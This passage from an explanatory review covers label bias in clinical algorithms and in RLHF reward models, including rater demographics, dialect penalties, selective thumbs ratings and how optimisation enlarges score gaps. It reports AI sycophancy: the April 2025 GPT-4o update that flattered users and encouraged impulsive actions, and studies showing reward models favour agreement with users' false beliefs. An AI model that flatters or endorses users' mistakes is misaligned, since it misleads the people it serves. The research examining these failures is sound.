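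Ceccon and colleagues call removing only the column that records the group "fairness through unawareness". This often achieves little because other inputs reveal the group, as in the admissions experiment. A developer may therefore have to remove a set of related inputs, some of which may also be evidence of disease.

The test is hard to apply because the correlation with the true outcome is usually unknown. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a small sample, which may be enough for choosing inputs even if it is too small for training a model. Without such a sample, the developer has to make assumptions. In the researchers' simulations of reoffending after 25,918 felony arrests, leaving out neighbourhood helped when they assumed that otherwise similar people from heavily policed areas offended less, but hurt when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently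 more.

Even a well-chosen model with fewer inputs can make systematic errors. In Mikhaeil and colleagues' policing simulation, the errors of both the fuller and the smaller regression varied with neighbourhood, but the corrected model's errors did not. Leaving out inputs is therefore a fallback for when the developer knows too little to correct the label.

### Adding the group as an input

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) argues for the opposite approach, giving the model each person's race, when another input is less reliable for one group. Its example is family history of colorectal cancer. A doctor may not ask about it, or the patient may not know, and the record may then wrongly suggest that no relative had the disease.

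One study covered 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the cancer under study (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though slightly more of them developed it within ten years. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of the cancer among white participants but 0.98 times the odds among Black participants, so it was essentially useless for predicting the cancer in Black participants.

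A model without race has to give the answer about family history the same weight for everyone. The fitted factor was 1.26, a compromise between the groups, and the model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Zink and colleagues then added race, both on its own and in combination with family history, so the answer could have a different weight in each group. The new model was better calibrated for both groups, and the share of Black participants in the half of people with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

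Ranking improved much less, with the overall AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613, which was not quite statistically significant. Most of the benefit was in estimating the level of risk correctly, which matters when a clinic invites everyone above a fixed threshold for screening. Unreliable family histories may not be the only cause. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer, which the researchers say probably also reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment.

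The case against including race rests partly on past harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* attributes delayed diagnoses and transplants to the race multiplier in the kidney equation. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* adds the example of a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The calculator gave lower estimates for Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged them from trying and made another caesarean more likely. If worse care had contributed to the lower success rates in the data, the calculator was passing on an offset in its label.

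Were and colleagues also point out that definitions of race differ between countries and change over time, so a coefficient learned in one place may mean something else in another. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using membership of a protected group may violate the US legal doctrine of "no disparate treatment", and they do not recommend it in general. Some hospitals will still have to decide case by case, and Runquist gives health system leaders criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model.

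### When to leave the group out and when to add it

Zink and colleagues note that adding race may not help if the label is biased. Combining the formula for leaving out inputs with the additive label model shows when it does. Let Δₓ be the real difference in the condition between groups among people who are alike in all the other inputs. A model given the group as an input learns a difference of Δₓ + δ, while a model whose inputs carry no information about the group learns a difference of zero. If Δₓ and δ are the same for everyone, adding the group reduces the squared error on the condition only if the offset δ is smaller in size than Δₓ.

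Suppose the real difference is 1. If the offset is 0.5, the model learns a difference of 1.5, which is closer to the truth than zero, so adding the group helps. If the offset is −1.5, the model learns −0.5, which has the wrong sign, so leaving the group out is better. Leaving it out is also better if the offset is 1.5, because the model learns 2.5, which has the right sign but is further from the truth than zero.

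Adding race as an input improves predictions in the colorectal cancer study but makes predictions of need worse in the cost study. The cancer study took its outcome from surveys, cancer registries and death records, and its findings held up under other definitions of that outcome. If these sources missed more cancers in Black participants, the model would learn too small a difference, but adding race would still move its predictions in the right direction. In the cost study, a model given race learns to predict lower spending for Black patients than for other patients who are equally ill, although their need is no lower.

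In many hospitals, both problems occur at once. A group with poor access to care may have incomplete medical histories, which is a reason to add the group as an input, but also too few diagnoses in the label, which is a reason to leave it out. Correcting the label first resolves this conflict. Once the offset is close to zero, only the real difference remains, and the group becomes a useful input. In the policing simulation, for example, including neighbourhood could make an ordinary regression worse at predicting offending, but when Mikhaeil and colleagues removed it from their corrected model, accuracy fell slightly and the errors began to vary by neighbourhood.

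In practice, a small reference sample can settle whether to include group membership as an input. The developer trains the model with and without it, then compares both versions with the reference measurements, separately for each group. Comparing them with the training label instead would almost always favour the version that includes group membership.

### Imposing equal error rates or scores

Developers can also force a model to treat groups equally by some statistical measure. Common choices are equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, and equal shares of true cases among the people the model flags. Grote and Keeling explain that a model cannot satisfy all three when the condition is more common in one group, unless its predictions are perfect. Developers therefore have to choose among them, and the debate is usually about which kind of error does more harm.

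Label bias creates a more basic problem, because the developer normally counts errors against the recorded label. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are sick, and doctors diagnose 80 of the sick people in group A and 50 in group B. A model that flags 80% of the sick people and 5% of the healthy people in both groups, regardless of diagnosis, is equally accurate for both.

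The model looks unfair when its results are compared with the diagnoses. In group A, 45 healthy people and 16 undiagnosed sick people are counted as false positives, which is 61 of the 920 people recorded as healthy (6.6%). In group B, the count is 45 healthy people and 40 undiagnosed sick people, or 85 of 950 (8.9%). The developer could equalise the rates by changing only group B's results, but would have to remove about 22 of its 85 apparent false positives, and nearly half of those 85 people are sick. Equalising the rates this way would remove correct detections from the group whose illnesses doctors already miss more often.

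Equalising the false negative rate does no harm in this example, because the model already finds 80% of the diagnosed patients in each group. This assumes that the model finds undiagnosed patients as easily as diagnosed ones. If the undiagnosed cases are milder and the model finds only 20% of them, it detects 68 of the 100 sick people in group A (64 diagnosed and 4 undiagnosed) but only 50 in group B (40 and 10). The measured detection rate is still 80% in both groups, so a developer who imposed the constraint would believe it had worked.

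Another option is to require the same average score, or the same share of people selected, in each group. This removes the offset if the groups are equally sick. Otherwise, it also removes the real difference between them, the same mistake as correcting the label by the difference in averages. In the cost study, Black patients were sicker on average, so selecting equal shares of both groups would have passed over many Black patients with greater needs.

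All of these constraints work better when the developer counts errors against reference measurements. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 people from each group would include about 100 who are sick. An 80% detection rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A sample of this size is large enough to reveal the gap between 68% and 50%, but too small to set thresholds precisely.

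Equal error rates, even when measured correctly, describe only the model. Grote and Keeling argue that fairness should be judged by the final decision, which a doctor usually makes with the model's help. They cite an experiment on criminal risk scores in which people who saw the scores tended to adjust them upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones. They know of no similar study in health care, but if doctors made such adjustments, diagnoses would be unequal even if the model's error rates were equal.

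## How ratings and preferences carry group traits into reward models

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make its answers useful. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as three stages:

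1. Developers fine-tune the model on a curated set of prompts and example answers.
2. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Each choice is a preference label. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
3. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had after the first stage.

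The reward model usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_i and r_j are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that a rater chooses answer i, a gap (r_i − r_j) of 1 implies 73%, and a gap of 2 implies 88%. Conversely, if raters choose answer i with probability p, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

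The rating is a proxy label for the quality of the answer, but the formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scored every answer to one person's questions half a point too low, the offset would cancel. A similar offset in a hospital's patient scores does harm because patients compete with each other for places. A group trait therefore distorts the training of a language model only if it changes the score differences between answers to the same prompt.

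Group traits can enter a reward model through who rates the answers, whose language or views an answer resembles, and which users choose to leave feedback.

### Who does the rating

Early raters were unrepresentative of users. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, while Anthropic's were largely white. OpenAI selected raters who tended to agree with each other, and its raters agreed 76% of the time, compared with 63% for Anthropic's. Selecting for agreement makes labels more consistent, but it can exclude people whose views differ from the majority's.

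Suppose 70% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.8, and 30% to a group that prefers it with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the fitted reward gap between the answers is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Fitting each group separately would give gaps of 1.39 and −1.39. The pooled gap implies a mild preference for answer 1, which neither group has. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters only brings the estimate closer to 0.49.

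The gap depends heavily on the mix of raters. It would be zero with equal numbers from each group, as if the answers were equally good, and −0.49 with the proportions reversed. Majority voting makes the larger group's preference look stronger. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each pair, answer 1 wins 68% of the time and the gap rises to 0.74.

A reward model normally receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater. A diagnostic model can often infer a patient's group from an X-ray or a blood test, but a reward model usually can't infer a rater's group from its inputs, so it can learn only an average over raters. When raters write their own prompts, however, the wording or subject may reveal something about them.

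Whether the pooled score is biased depends on the target condition. If answer 1 is factually correct, the second group's labels are wrong and pull the score away from the truth. If the answers differ only in tone, neither group is mistaken, and the average over all intended users might be a reasonable target. The raters' average estimates that target only if the raters resemble those users.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how much ratings differ between groups. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. The answers concerned gender-related topics and came from a model without safety filters. All participants rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, and the analysis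 adjusted for country, age, gender, politics and ethnicity.

Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not points on the five-point scale.

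Most of the disagreement was among people in the same group. Participants rated the same answer differently in 85% of cases. Even within a single group, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rater's gender or politics is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer, but small average differences between groups can still affect a model trained on thousands of ratings.

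To test this, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They trained directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Answers scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

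The experiment is good evidence that group differences in ratings can affect a model's behaviour, but it does not show which group's ratings produce better answers. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But if it scores emotional awareness more like white or liberal participants do, models trained on their ratings will score higher for that reason alone.

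Some kinds of judgement vary much less between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) showed each of its everyday scenarios to ten people, who chose the better action. On average, people of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that showed a given psychological trait about equally often. Developers therefore can't assume that a group difference in toxicity ratings applies to other questions.

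A language model used as a rater can also agree more closely with some demographic groups than with others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with human annotators in content moderation. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three datasets other than the one the annotators had labelled, the models' judgements were consistently furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When they used the annotators' dataset instead, the closest groups varied from model to model.

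### The rater's working conditions

The same person may also judge differently under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. They describe a method for testing this hypothesis but present no data. The evidence they cite for strain among raters comes mainly from content moderation, where workers screen violent or abusive material. They say direct evidence from preference rating is limited.

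They calculate how large the effect could be. If raters make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points, the pooled probability rises by 3 points. For two otherwise equal answers, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53, which produces a reward gap of 0.12.

A large workforce would not average this out, because raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may shift in the same direction. Sharing conditions also makes the shift harder to measure. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters who work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same cluster, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the shift, and neither would testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same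 workforce.

The effects of raters' states on their ratings could be mistaken for group traits. If a company sent most of its distressing prompts to a contractor in one country, raters there might favour different answers because of how the work affected them. An analyst comparing countries could mistake this for a cultural difference.

The proposed audit would give several models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how early and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. The planned pilot uses three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. Even a positive result would not show that the raters' state was the cause, because the versions also differ in training data and methods. Testing the cause would require a controlled experiment or records of what each rater read and chose over time, which companies rarely release.

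### Whose language or views the answer resembles

A reward model can also score two equally good answers differently because one resembles the speech of a particular group. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rejected Dialects* by comparing African American Language (AAL) with what they call White Mainstream English, often known as Standard American English. AAL is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada.

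They started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, each with one better and one worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAL using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked. If translation preserves the meaning, the better answer should still be better. They then gave both versions to 17 reward models.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) version than on the mainstream version, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, where a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in the mainstream version but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in the AAL version.

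The drop in accuracy may be partly due to under-representation of AAL in the training data, and raters' labels may also have been biased. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the datasets used to train reward models, and in earlier work that they cite, AAL posts were more likely to be labelled offensive. Comparing finished reward models cannot separate the two causes, so the drop does not establish label bias.

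The team also tested whether reward models score AAL lower regardless of which answer is better. On the translated answers, all 17 models gave higher average scores to the mainstream version, with standardised differences of 0.44 to 1.03. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from Twitter, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

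The mixed result weakens the case for a general penalty on AAL. Part of the penalty on the translations may be for awkward text, because AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated one set of output from the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the texts in the human-written test were not answers to anything, so the researchers had to leave the prompt blank, which also weakens that test. Pairs of real answers written by AAL speakers would be a better way to test for a penalty than either method.

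Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English above one in AAL. Training on such scores would discourage a language model from replying in the user's dialect. Whether that is an error depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

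*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined opinions instead of dialect. The study had seven open reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then converted the scores for each question into percentages that sum to 100. It compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using a measure of alignment that runs from 0 to 1.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, alignment with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Rankings of groups by alignment were more consistent across models. On the survey questions, these rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models, with 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models' scores were closest to the opinions of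 people from the American South and people with less formal education.

This consistency might arise because the reward models give all the options nearly the same score, rather than because of shared opinions in the training data. The resulting percentages would then be nearly equal, and the best-matching group would be the one whose members are most evenly split. Several such models would rank the groups alike without favouring anyone's views.

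Opinion questions also have no correct answer against which to measure an offset, but a second test in the same study uses questions that do. Each question is about a short story involving two people from different groups, such as which of them committed a crime. When the story doesn't include that information, the correct answer is "unknown". One reward model, Beaver, never scored that option highest, while two others scored it highest too often. The errors varied between models, so they are not evidence of one stereotype that all reward models share.

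Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to represent, for instance by adding that the user was born female. This had very little effect, and most models matched the groups better without the instruction. The study dates mostly from the third quarter of 2024, and Elle recommends repeating it on newer models.

### Which users leave feedback

Developers also collect ratings from their products' users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few users press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for software developers rated about 0.6% of its replies, and that these ratings appeared in 2% of conversations.

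Users who rate answers tend to be very pleased or, more often, annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. In simulations on a public dataset with increasingly unequal response rates, the share of positive ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

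Ratings could carry a group trait into a reward model if groups differ in how often they report dissatisfaction. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 exchanges with a chatbot and are satisfied with 800 of them. Satisfied users in both groups press thumbs-up 2% of the time. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 10% of the time in group A and 4% in group B.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
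|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Group B | 16 | 8 | 67% |

The groups are equally satisfied, but group A's ratings make it look much less satisfied. This offset comes from the user, not the answer, so it would cancel if the same user compared two answers to the same prompt. The difference in how many ratings each group gives would not cancel. Group A supplies 60% of all ratings and 71% of the complaints, so if the groups dislike different things, the reward model will mostly learn what group A dislikes. Nobody chose this mix of raters, because it depends on which users press the rating buttons.

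Thumbs ratings pose another problem because they usually cover only one answer per prompt. If group A's questions tend to get longer or more technical answers, a reward model may learn to penalize length or technical detail, even though the low ratings reflect how readily group A complains.

The response rates in this example are invented. Morandi and Viswanathan examined differences by topic and satisfaction, not by demographic group. There is some evidence that response varies with habits of use. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about chatbots, 81% of the people who answered every section used chatbots daily, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with ChatGPT, but only 20 of those who stopped had rated it.

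Developers can instead record what users do, such as copying an answer into a document, without asking for a rating. These data are also selective. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so not copying a reply does not mean they were dissatisfied.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

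The best-known failure of live user ratings came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

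In a small trial before release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and released the update because the other results looked good. The trial measured success partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to training, so it could not be an independent check.

In this episode, users' approval was a flawed proxy for the quality of the answers, but not a demographic one. Training on it made the answers worse. OpenAI's account does not mention differences between groups of users or suggest that age, sex, race or dialect played a part.

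Live ratings may be especially prone to this fault. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but have not tested, that raters reward agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may hold the mistaken belief it contains. Chatbot users always rate replies to their own prompts, while paid raters often judge replies to other people's.

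### How training enlarges an offset

Unlike a diagnostic model, which makes predictions about whichever patients arrive, a reward model influences the answers it is given, because training makes the language model produce more of the kinds of answer that score highly. A small offset in the scores can therefore become a large difference in the language model's behaviour.

In the idealised version of the third stage, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The strength of optimisation, β, is higher when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. If one answer scores g points higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^(βg).

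The table applies this to two answers that were equally likely before training. The 0.12 gap comes from the example of raters under strain, and the 0.49 gap comes from the example of two groups of raters. The values of β are illustrative.

| Strength of optimisation β | Higher-scoring answer, gap of 0.12 | Higher-scoring answer, gap of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 62% |
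| 5 | 65% | 92% |
| 10 | 77% | 99% |

At β = 1, the language model gives each answer as often as the raters chose it. Stronger optimisation (a higher β) exaggerates their preferences. In the two-group example, 38% of all choices were for answer 2, but at β = 10 the model almost never gives it.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for any characteristic that an answer either has or lacks. If a share p of the original model's answers have the characteristic, training changes that share by

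p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers with the characteristic, m₀ is the average among the others, and Z is the average over all answers. For the gap of 0.49 at β = 1, this gives 0.25 × 0.63 / 1.32, or 0.12, which matches the rise from 50% to 62%.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the original model almost always or almost never gives answers of that kind. A reward model that penalised African American Language would therefore change little in a language model that hardly ever wrote it, though it would still make the dialect harder to introduce. The averages also depend heavily on the highest scores when β is large. Answers that score lower on average can still become more common if a few of them score extremely high, so average scores alone do not always predict the effect of strong optimisation.

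Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement with users' false beliefs. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

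They then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a simple form of optimisation that becomes stronger as the number of answers grows. Generating more answers made the chosen one more likely to endorse the mistake where agreement had scored higher, and less likely where correction had. This supports the theory, because the direction of the change depended on the sign of the gap. The language model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

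The theory applies equally to dialect or political opinion, but the experiments measured only agreement. Elle, like Mire and colleagues, examined reward models' scores without training a language model on them. Ali and colleagues trained language models on different groups' ratings but did not test whether stronger optimisation widened the gaps. It is therefore still uncertain how much a demographic offset grows in practice.

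Researchers cannot detect such growth from the reward score itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments in which researchers trained language models against one reward model and judged the answers with a larger one, which they treated as the ground truth. Scores from the first reward model kept rising after scores from the larger one had begun to fall.

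## Checking and correcting reward labels

Each of the clinical checks has a counterpart for the ratings that developers use to train language models. Researchers have carried out some of these counterparts, at least partly, but others are still only proposals. The relevant traits are the rater's own and those that an answer suggests about its author, such as dialect.

### Predicting ratings from traits

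The counterpart of a demographics-only baseline is a model that predicts ratings without the text of the answers. For ratings of single answers, it can be fit on the rater's age, sex, race and education alone. When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, those traits can't predict which position the preferred answer will be in, so the baseline also needs a few surface features of each answer, such as its length and dialect. It can then learn, for example, that older raters choose shorter answers. If its accuracy came close to the reward model's, the reward model might have learned little beyond such patterns. The version for paired answers is a proposal, not an established test.

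*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model, with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use, to predict how individual people rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. The data contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number.

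Raters' traits improved predictions somewhat when the test raters had also appeared in training, but their identification numbers helped much more. The traits added almost nothing for new raters. The traits had mainly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, because the model could use that combination as an identification number.

A response's surface features can matter more to its rating than anything known about the rater. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text features meant to capture the qualities participants had said they valued. Information about the individual participant improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage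 points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points.

These results suggest that group traits rarely dominate ratings the way sex dominated the testosterone labels, but they don't rule out smaller average differences between groups.

### Scoring the reward model within groups of raters

A reviewer can also measure how often a reward model matches each group's choices. In the earlier example, 70% of raters usually preferred answer 1 and the other 30% usually preferred answer 2. A reward model that scores answer 1 higher matches 62% of all choices, but it matches 80% of the larger group's choices and only 20% of the smaller group's.

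Agreement between a reward model and a group can be low because the group's members disagree with one another. If 60% of a group's choices on some pair favour one answer, no reward model can match more than 60% of them. The reviewer therefore needs to estimate the highest agreement possible for each group, which requires several of its members to rate the same pair. PRISM has only one rater per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset, Community Alignment, which includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. That makes the estimate feasible, although dividing ten raters into groups leaves few in each. Elle's related comparison of reward models with survey answers measured agreement with opinions, not with choices between chatbot replies.

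Comparing average scores across groups of users is less informative. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, had eight reward models score 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields, which they treated as occupational groups. They assumed the abstracts were equally good and found that every model's scores differed significantly between fields. But a penalty shared by all answers to economists' questions would cancel in training. The fields also differ in subject and writing style, so the score differences are weak evidence of unfairness to groups of people.

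### Changing only the dialect or the stated identity

Mire and colleagues scored the same texts in two dialects, which is equivalent to changing a patient's group trait. A reviewer could do the same with a stated identity, for example by changing the age a user mentions in a prompt.

The important measurement is the gap in reward scores between a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Suppose the two answers score 2.0 and 1.0 in one dialect and 1.2 and 0.9 in another. The lower scores are harmless in themselves, but the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3, which lowers the implied probability that a rater prefers the better answer from 73% to 57% under the Bradley-Terry formula.

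An edit may also make the text worse, as awkward translation may have done in the dialect study. Audits of image reward models face a similar problem. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes a test that changes one attribute within a single image to separate a preference for a demographic group from a preference for image fidelity. A proposed control for text is to make equally large edits that carry no group information, such as swapping in synonyms, and subtract their effect.

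### Comparing ratings with correct answers

For questions with a known answer, correctness can serve as the reference measurement, though raters are often poor at recognising it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Their average accuracy rating was 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Once participants learned which answers were correct, their trust rose by 0.45 points for correct answers and fell by 1.42 for incorrect ones.

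People also don't necessarily prefer the advice that helps them most. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice about whether claims were true. Participants' favorite style did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the style that improved it most ranked in the middle of their preferences.

To find label bias, a reviewer could have different groups of raters compare pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, varying which answer is more fluent. Suppose that raters in one group choose the correct answer 80% of the time when the two are equally fluent, but 60% of the time when the wrong one is more fluent. The reward gap between the correct and wrong answers that best fits their choices falls from 1.39 to 0.41, so being more fluent adds about one point of reward for this group. If it added two points for another group, the two groups would label the same pairs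 differently, even though the facts were the same. This design is a proposal, and the numbers are invented.

### When disagreement is not an error

The clinical analogy fails for many other ratings. A patient's kidney function has a true value regardless of the lab result, but there may be no correct level of bluntness for a chatbot's reply. Two groups of raters can disagree because they want different things, and adjusting their ratings until they matched would destroy information about what each group wants.

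Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics cure flu. One answer is a fluent, confident yes, and the other is a clumsily worded no, with the explanation that a virus causes flu. If one group of raters tends to choose the fluent answer, those ratings are errors, no matter how many people agree.

Two groups can prefer different levels of directness without either being mistaken. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited drafts written in either a "high-context" style, which leaves more implied, or a more explicit "low-context" style. On a measure of how much of the draft they kept, Japanese participants averaged 0.904 for the high-context drafts and 0.869 for the low-context ones. Americans kept slightly more of the low-context drafts, but that difference was not significant. The gap among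 Japanese participants was small, and individuals can differ from their group. *Whose Norms?* (2026) uses test cases in which a person's own wish, such as a wish for directness, conflicts with what their culture expects.

Ordinary preference labels cannot distinguish these cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two answers reveal the average preference but not why people disagree. The table shows three situations in which raters who must choose between two answers split evenly.

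| Situation | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their own earlier choice | Raters choose "tie" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses inconsistently | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds the answers equal | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people twice distinguishes the second situation from the others, and allowing ties identifies the third. In general, lasting disagreement can be measured as the rate at which different raters disagree minus the rate at which raters contradict themselves. In the example with groups of 70% and 30%, those rates are 47% and 32%, a difference of 15 percentage points. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data. Real raters may remember their first choice and repeat it, which would exaggerate lasting disagreement.

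A rater who keeps disagreeing with a label when asked again can still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates labelling errors caused by a difficult item, by a rater's stable tendencies, and by passing conditions such as fatigue. In one of its illustrations, a rater twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures.

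The following rule combines these ideas. It is a proposal, and would itself need testing:

1. Ask the same raters again and allow ties. If the groups no longer differ, the original difference was probably noise or indifference.
2. If they still differ, find out whether the answers make different factual claims. If so, show the raters the evidence and let them choose again.
3. Treat a choice as an error if it favours a false claim over a true one, even if the rater rejects the evidence.
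4. If the groups still differ when both answers are factually sound, treat the difference as one of preference and keep it.

The second step requires a standard of evidence, and people disagree about that too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Developers therefore have to choose a standard and defend it openly.

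Annotation error may be the smaller part of the problem with reward labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely annotation error. The rest don't necessarily reflect differences between groups of raters, because vague prompts also cause disagreement.

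### Recruiting and recording a wider range of raters

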